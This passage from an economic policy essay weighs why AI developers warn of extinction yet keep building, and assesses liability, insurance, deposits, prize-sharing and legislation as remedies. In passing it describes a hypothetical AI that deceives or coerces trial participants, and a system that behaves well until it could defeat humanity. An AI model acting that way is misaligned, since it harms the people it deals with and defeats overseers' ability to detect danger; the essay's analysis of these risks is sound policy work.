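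Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which is four to six times as long as the 14 days. He is willing to have Anthropic wait that long if its rivals must wait too. A developer worried about falling behind would make this kind of offer, because a wait that binds everyone barely changes its position relative to its competitors, whereas each extra day it waits alone gives them a day to catch up.

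But the figures would be the same if Anthropic had chosen 14 days because the wait would barely slow its progress and would impress the public. To tell which explanation is right, we'd need to know how much the wait slows the company, which depends on how much of its progress comes from using its newest model straight away.

OpenAI has also postponed a large payday for its owners. Altman said in September that the company wouldn't sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Delaying the sale doesn't by itself slow the development of AI.

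Governments have added very little pressure. On 29 September six companies signed an accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws or real enforcement, while models were "growing more powerful by the day".

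### Lobbying against rules, and the charge of regulatory capture

Some of the same companies and people have resisted AI rules for years. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models adopt safety plans, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. A year later Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were among the backers of Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million to support politicians who favor light regulation of AI. Brockman has since signed a proposal for limits on superintelligence.

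A company can oppose one state's law and still want a national or international one, and both of these examples are older than the events that changed Amodei's mind. They still make it hard to describe OpenAI as a company that has long wanted someone to restrain the whole industry. That description fits Anthropic better, since Amodei has argued for regulation since at least 2023, though not for a slowdown.

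David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, thinks the calls for limits are an attempt at regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. In September he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". After the November plan he argued that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that businesses with many small custom models can't.

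He's right that fixed costs favor large companies, but how much this matters depends on which models the law covers. Amodei's outline is for legislation on frontier AI, so a business that adapts a small model for its own customers might be exempt. Some safety advocates would object to that exemption, because people can download small models and remove their safeguards.

The waiting period is also an odd choice for a company that only wants to burden its competitors. It would most hurt developers that use powerful models to build even more powerful ones, including Anthropic, and wouldn't hurt a startup that doesn't do this.

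A leading company can still gain from rules that make it harder for others to catch up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the dangers of a commercial race, but points out that Anthropic was winning it. When he wrote, the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. By November investors could trade those shares, and Parekh, citing Reuters, reports that they rose about 8% in early trading after Amodei announced his plan. Investors evidently didn't expect the plan to harm the company much, though we can't tell why from one morning's trading. They may have thought that it would hurt rivals more, that Congress would never pass it, or that avoiding a disaster was worth a few weeks' delay.

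In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) suspects a different motive, arguing that talk of an apocalypse draws attention away from data centers and AI weapons while executives get extremely rich. Warnings can have that effect, but a company that wanted to avoid scrutiny would take a risk by telling the public that its product might kill everyone. Within days of the September warnings, members of Congress were asking to stay in session to deal with AI.

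Amodei's plan has so far won him few political allies. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that it was poorly received outside Anthropic. If the plan was meant to capture regulators, it has not yet succeeded.

### What the staff say

Employees have less to gain than founders from misleading the public. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years training models there and at OpenAI, and wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that executives and senior researchers often speak moderately to the press but express much more fear in private.

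Many people in the industry backed him. Anna Wang of Anthropic, who used to work at Google DeepMind, said that her peers commonly share his view and that nobody yet has a viable scientific plan for dealing with AI that improves itself. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI didn't know what probability to give literal extinction, but called the pace of progress "frankly terrifying". Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone.

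Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reports that Sacks suggested Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated". But Coxon accused his own employer of irresponsibility, and a former employee of a competitor supported him. It's more plausible that these people mean what they say, although those who speak up may be more worried than their colleagues. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones.

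Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, said he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival, and expected many colleagues to feel the same. Taken literally, this means he values survival at more than 100 times his shares in the company. If he counted only his own life and those of three relatives, at the official value of $10 million each, one percentage point of survival would be worth $400,000 to him. If his shares are worth more than that, he either cares about more people than himself and his family or values their lives above the official figure. In either case, he places a much higher value on survival than Grace's developer, who valued humanity's future at less than ten careers.

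Zeteo's writers ask whether Thomas and his colleagues would really give up their shares once those shares brought in billions. But nobody is offering them the trade Thomas describes. In the earlier example, resigning had a one-in-1,000 chance of stopping a project with a 10% extinction risk, so it improved everyone's chance of survival by 0.01 percentage points. Someone could sincerely accept Thomas's trade and still refuse one a hundred times worse. Thomas may also think he can reduce the danger more by staying.

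Coxon's resignation had more influence than that example suggests. It didn't stop either company, but his warning reached millions of people, and Amodei published his call for a slowdown four days later. Public pressure and the coming elections may also have affected when Amodei published it, since Congress was already under pressure to act. An employee who leaves publicly when the press and politicians are ready to listen has more leverage than one who is just replaced.

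Amodei describes a quieter way for staff to influence companies. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is his own account, and he has an interest in showing that Anthropic improves the industry. But if it's accurate, scarce employees can make careful behavior profitable, which gives the sceptic of 2015 some support. This probably works best for practices that cost a company less than losing good applicants would.

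### Four explanations of the same behavior

Developers who warn of extinction and keep building could be doing so for several reasons.

| Explanation | What we would expect to see | What fits | What fits poorly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private gain outweighs private risk | They admit the danger, keep building, and accept delays only long enough to protect themselves | Leaders who estimate 10% or more and keep building; calls for a short delay | Staff who say they would give up their shares for a slightly safer world |
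| Rivals have trapped them | They want limits on everyone and do little alone | Amodei's 60 to 90 days for all companies, against 14 for Anthropic alone | OpenAI's praise of competition; money spent on opposing AI rules |
| They think the gamble is good for everyone | They would reject a long halt even if every rival joined it | Amodei calls a pause undesirable; OpenAI calls it imperative to continue | Staff who see no workable safety plan and want to stop training |
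| They don't believe their own warnings | They avoid costly steps and favor rules that hurt competitors more | Small voluntary limits; a rise in Anthropic's share price | Coxon's resignation; warnings from people who have left; delayed training |

The last explanation is weak for the researchers, who have little to gain from a false alarm and some of whom have given up their jobs. It's harder to rule out for executives, because their voluntary steps have been modest and could have come from either fear or cynicism. Yudkowsky and Soares suggested a middle possibility, in which founders accept the argument that AI threatens extinction but don't feel that it could happen to them.

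The trap has become a more plausible explanation since 2025, at least for Anthropic, but it competes less directly with the others than the table suggests. A selfish developer and an unselfish one can both fear losing to a reckless rival, and both would then ask for limits on everyone. The 2026 appeals show that some leaders want the race to slow down, but even if the race ended, those leaders might still take more risk than society should.

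Private gain is hardest to separate from a sincere belief that the gamble is good for everyone. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. He writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he survived a cancer that doctors couldn't have treated fifty years ago. Faster medical progress would benefit him and billions of others, so both motives give him reason to keep building, and to slow down if a short delay would make AI much safer. The motives would lead to different choices only if humanity needed a delay so long that today's builders might not live to see the benefits.

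How developers lobby on a specific bill in Congress would show more than further essays, particularly about which developers are trapped by competition and which are insincere. If the bill included a waiting period, developers who want binding limits on themselves and their rivals would lobby to keep it, while those who only want to look responsible could praise the idea in public and ask legislators to remove it.

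## Ways to bring the private calculation into line

A builder may take too much risk because other people bear most of the loss, because a rival would launch anyway, or because the builder underestimates the danger. Making builders pay for harm addresses the first problem, and sharing the prize among competitors addresses the second. An insurer or auditor with no stake in the project's success can help with the third.

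### Liability

Economists' usual remedy for an externality is to charge whoever causes it. A carbon tax can do this because every ton of carbon dioxide does roughly the same harm and governments can count the tons. But nobody can measure how much danger a particular decision at an AI company adds, so Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, prefers lawsuits to a tax. Victims can often trace an injury to a particular AI system and the companies behind it.

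American law makes such lawsuits hard to win. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of Weil's research, explains that victims generally have to prove negligence. To do that, they must name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and not building the system doesn't count.

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues that courts or legislatures should apply strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. The law already treats people who blast with dynamite or keep pet tigers this way. Strict liability would also reward companies for inventing new precautions, whereas negligence law requires only well-established ones.

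Even strict liability has the two limits mentioned earlier: no court survives an extinction, and a company can't pay more than it owns.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes making AI companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe before it happens, because a catastrophe could leave nobody alive to collect damages. If an AI system causes a small accident that could easily have been much worse, the company would pay punitive damages for the danger as well as compensation for the injuries.

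He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and deceives or coerces people into taking a risky drug. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so compensation totals $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is $2 billion, so each participant receives a further $20 million.

The $2 billion award covers the whole risk only if every equally dangerous deployment leads to a small accident. If only one in ten does, the company expects to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk, and the award would have to be $20 billion to cover it.

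Under this method, the damages for risking extinction could be far more than a company can pay. If the lives of everyone now alive are valued at $82 quadrillion, a 0.2% chance of extinction would call for damages of $164 trillion. A company worth $1 trillion could pay for a risk of at most about one in 82,000. Losing the whole company is still a frightening penalty, but it can't get any larger, so a company facing it would have no further financial reason to reduce a 10% risk to 1%.

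Weil concedes that the law would have to change a lot. Punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, courts dislike awards that are a high multiple of the compensation (200 times in his example), and there is no precedent for basing an award on a disaster that didn't happen. He thinks legislation is the more likely route. Legislation could also set out the rules in advance, whereas judges can only decide cases as they arise, which may be too late if AI improves very quickly.

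Juries would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Weil replies that any policy for reducing AI risk depends on such an estimate, and that a jury would at least have seen how the system failed. This is a fair reply to people who prefer regulation, but seeing one failure may not help a jury much in estimating a risk of 0.2%.

A commenter on Weil's summary worried that companies would learn to prevent only the small accidents. For example, a developer could train a system not to deceive people in clinical trials without making it any less dangerous when more is at stake. Weil accepts the problem and would award punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the small accident would also have reduced the larger risk. He also accepts that his scheme works badly if developers don't expect near misses. This is a serious limitation for extinction risk, because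 a system might have good reason to behave well until it could defeat humanity.

Liability also cannot reach a company that only speeds up the AI race. Weil imagines that Meta publishes a model, Chinese companies learn from it, and OpenAI responds by rushing out a system that hurts people. No court would hold Meta responsible for that harm.

### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous capabilities. A company that could neither find an affordable policy nor raise enough capital to insure itself would not be allowed to deploy its system.

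Insurance mainly corrects for the builder's optimism. An insurer collects the same premium however profitable the AI turns out to be, and loses money if it underestimates the danger, so it has little reason to convince itself that the risk is low. But like the builder, an insurer would never have to pay a claim after an extinction. It would charge for that risk only if the policy also covered punitive damages for near misses.

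Some scholars prefer a model like the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which required American nuclear plant operators to buy insurance but capped their liability. Weil rejects a cap for AI because it would leave the public bearing the risk of the worst accidents. Regulators can also require nuclear plants to be safe because engineers know how to make them safe, whereas nobody knows how to do this for AI at any level of capability.

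*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little evidence that the major AI developers could not pay their legal liabilities, and treats other distortions as more important, such as the pressure to win the market quickly. That may be right for ordinary accidents, but no developer could pay for a catastrophe that killed hundreds of millions of people.

The same study warns that an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident could devastate the whole industry, so each company's carelessness endangers its competitors' business. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer that would put the leading developers' own money at stake, enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pool safety research. Sharing the cost of accidents would give developers a reason to watch each other, but they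 would still have no financial reason to care about losses that the insurer doesn't cover.

Commercial insurers may be unwilling to cover AI developers. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, describes them as pulling back from AI and proposes policies to develop a market for AI insurance. Until that market exists, compulsory insurance could effectively ban any developer that can't insure itself, which would favor the richest companies.

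### A deposit paid in advance

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, David Tan proposes that a developer place a large sum with an independent custodian before deploying, which avoids the problem of collecting money after a disaster. The developer would get the money back after a safe deployment, but would lose it for deploying without an independent safety certificate, even if no harm followed.

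In Tan's model of the race, the loss *D* from a disaster cancels out because both players suffer it, but only the leader can lose a deposit. If the deposit is *X* and the winner takes the whole prize, the payoffs are

$$L=(1-p)V-p(D+X)-I$$

$$F=-pD$$

The player now prefers to lead only if

$$V>\frac{I+pX}{1-p}$$

A planner who counts both players' losses waits until *V* is above (*I* + 2*pD*)/(1 − *p*). The two expressions are equal when the deposit, *X*, is 2*D*. It has to be that large because the leader would otherwise ignore both the rival's loss, which it doesn't care about, and its own, which it expects to suffer anyway. With the earlier figures (*I* = 1, *p* = 10% and *D* = 100), a deposit of 200 raises the smallest prize that justifies deployment from 1.1 to the planner's 23.3.

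Tan concedes that nobody could post such a deposit, since twice the cost of global ruin is more than any company or government owns.

His formula overstates the deposit needed, though. It treats the deposit as lost only if there is a disaster, which has a probability of *p*, but under his rule an uncertified developer always loses it. If the loss is certain, *pX* becomes *X*, and a deposit of 2*pD* is enough, which is 20 in the example instead of 200. The scheme is still unaffordable once the planner also counts the public. At a 1% risk, the deposit would have to be 1% of $82 quadrillion, or $820 trillion.

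A regulator who only wants to prevent uncertified launches can require a smaller deposit, because it then has to exceed what the developer gains by going first, not the harm to everyone. If the prize is 1.2, the developer gains only 0.08 by going first rather than following, so a deposit of 0.1 is enough. If the prize is 20, which is still too small to justify deployment in the planner's view, the deposit has to be more than 17. Tan accepts that a developer who expects total dominance might decide that launching is worth losing the deposit.

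He thinks even a smaller deposit would help, since it raises the threshold somewhat. He also expects it to reduce the risk of extinction as well as of lesser disasters, because both come from the same fault (an AI with the wrong aims) and a developer can't tell beforehand which it will get. The scheme then depends on the certificate being reliable, but researchers can't yet give reliable, quantified assurances about how an AI system will behave, so an inspector might certify a system that is still too dangerous.

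### Sharing the prize

A different way to slow the race is to make losing it less painful. If the loser receives a share *S* of the prize, the racers' threshold in Tan's model is *I*/((1 − 2*S*)(1 − *p*)). Setting this equal to the planner's threshold gives

$$S^*=\frac{pD}{I+2pD}$$

With the same figures as before, *S*\* is 10/21, or about 48%. Smaller shares achieve surprisingly little:

| Loser's share of the prize | Smallest prize that justifies deployment |
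| --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.1 |
| 25% | 2.2 |
| 40% | 5.6 |
| 45% | 11.1 |
| 47.6% | 23.3 |
| 50% | No prize is large enough |

A worse disaster pushes the required share even closer to half. At exactly half, neither player wants to go first, because the leader pays for deployment and gets nothing extra.

Tan suggests a "windfall clause", an idea from a 2020 report by O'Keefe and colleagues. He describes it as a treaty that redistributes the profits from AI after somebody succeeds.

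The effect of sharing the gains depends heavily on who receives them. If two companies split a prize equally, they have less reason to race each other, but they still keep all the gains while everyone else shares the danger. In the earlier example, the builder stood to gain $10 million and would accept a 50% risk, compared with 1.2% for society. Giving half the gain to a rival lowers the builder's threshold only to 33%. To lower it to 1.2%, the builder would have to give up nearly 99% of the gain and keep about $122,000, the same as the average person receives. A windfall clause that pays the public could close this gap in principle, but no treaty can redistribute the prestige of being first.

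The promise also has to be believable. Before the race ends, both sides may sincerely want the agreement, because neither knows who will win. Afterwards, the winner has a strong incentive to keep the prize. If the winner is a company, a government can tax it or a court can enforce the contract, unless the company has become more powerful than both. If the winner is a country with overwhelming military superiority, nobody can make it honor the agreement.

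A promise to share the prize deters deployment much less if the players doubt it will be kept. If both think there is a 50% chance that the winner will hand over the promised 48% share, the expected share is 24%, and a prize of 2.1 is enough to make them deploy, instead of 23.3. An exchange of shares or a joint project would be more convincing than a promise, because each side would own part of the winner before anyone won. Competition law might prevent such arrangements, but Weil suggests that exemptions may be justified to reduce the pressure to race.

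### Letting rivals check on each other

Inspections can reduce the pressure to race without changing the prize. Tan considers monitoring of computer hardware, independent safety audits, and requirements that developers be able to explain how their systems work. If these show that a rival is years from being able to deploy, the leader can act as if it had no competitors. In the example, the smallest prize that justifies deployment rises from 1.1 to 12.2. This is only about half of the planner's 23.3, because the leader still ignores its rival's losses.

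The effect may reverse near the end. A country that can see its rival is about to succeed may launch an unfinished and unsafe system to avoid losing everything. Similarly, Armstrong and colleagues found that teams that knew each other's capabilities took more risk than teams that knew only their own. Tan therefore recommends combining verification with prize-sharing, so that falling behind is less frightening. His deposit also needs inspectors, since a regulator can't punish an uncertified launch if nobody can tell what has been launched.

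Dario Amodei's plan to put independent evaluators inside AI companies could supply some of this information within democratic countries. It would reassure those countries less about China, where they couldn't count on the same access.

### Adopting AI gradually

Deposits and shared prizes affect the decision to launch, while *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, examines how quickly an economy should adopt a powerful technology once it exists. In their model, the technology makes many industries more productive but may turn out to be harmful, and society learns about the danger over time. The best policy is to adopt it slowly at first and faster later if no disaster occurs. Firms that ignore part of the damage adopt it too quickly.

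They also find that if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technological growth can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. A single rule for every industry helps but generally isn't enough, because the dangers differ between industries.

The result is a good reason to try AI in low-risk uses before high-risk ones. It is less useful against extinction, because gradual adoption relies on learning from experience. Ten safe years of AI in accounting are little evidence that the first superintelligent system will be safe, and if it isn't, people may not survive to learn from the mistake.

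### Rules in force and under discussion

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes the problem as a market failure. Companies have less reason to prevent harms that fall on third parties, especially if the harms are spread out, delayed or hard to trace. A company that delays a release to run more tests may also lose customers to a less careful rival. The report makes no policy recommendations and finds it uncertain whether existing liability law can deal with such harms, partly because developers, app makers and users all share responsibility for what an AI system does.

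That division of responsibility can weaken safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies an AI model to several competing firms, which build products with it. Competition generally leads those firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits, but the supplier may spend too little because it isn't fully paid for the benefits. The paper covers misuse, toxic output and misinformation, but the supplier would also be the company that could prevent an extinction.

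US state laws on the most advanced AI models mostly require disclosure. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have enacted legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for these models. Such laws don't directly make it more expensive to build dangerous models, but they can give insurers, courts and rivals information they would otherwise lack.

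The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks think existing law would be more effective (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, a new federal task force told developers to report such incidents immediately and repair any harm. But legal experts doubt that current law is strong enough, and few precedents show whether the developer or the user should pay when an AI agent causes damage.

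Members of Congress have proposed several ways to settle this:

- Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents, under both civil and criminal law, as Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reports.
- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
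- On the same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks, which Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes.
- A Senate draft from September would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

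The first two measures would hold developers liable for harms that leave survivors. Criminal penalties have an advantage over damages, because an executive can't escape prison by letting the company go bankrupt. Of these measures, only the power to block a model could work directly against extinction, because the government would use it before a disaster. Amodei's outline for legislation includes a similar power.

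### When policy slows AI too much

Matthew Barnett pointed out that officials have private incentives too, because they can take credit for a slowdown whose downsides fall on everyone. If he is also right that AI wasn't advancing much faster than society should want, a government with the power to block models could turn a small problem into a larger one.

Weil expects AI regulators, who know less about the technology than the companies do, to make some rules too strict and others too lax. As an example of rules that were too strict, he writes that American regulation almost entirely stifled the development of nuclear power, which has proved much safer than coal or gas.

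Liability can also make builders too cautious. In the earlier example, success was worth $1 quadrillion to the world, of which AI companies kept 1%, or $10 trillion. If they had to bear the full $82 quadrillion cost of extinction, they would accept a risk of at most 0.012%, about a hundredth of the risk society should accept. Charging builders for all the harm they do works only if they are also paid for all the good. Weil proposes rewarding the benefits directly, with grants, tax credits or prizes, instead of letting companies impose risks on others for free. That is sensible, but a government would need to estimate the benefits as well as the dangers.

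Officials can just as easily let companies go too fast. A president who wants to beat China, or to take credit for a booming economy, has a reason to do so. Bengio and colleagues write that policymakers who act too early can entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed.

Tan prefers too much delay to too little, because he considers the losses from delay finite and recoverable. He is right about lost income, but deaths are permanent. About 60 million people die each year. If safe AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to six million deaths, about as many as an extinction risk of 0.07% would cause on average, counting only people now alive. A year's delay that cut the risk from 10% to 9% would save more than ten times as many lives as it lost, but one that cut the risk by 0.05 percentage points would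 lose more lives than it saved, unless future people count as well.
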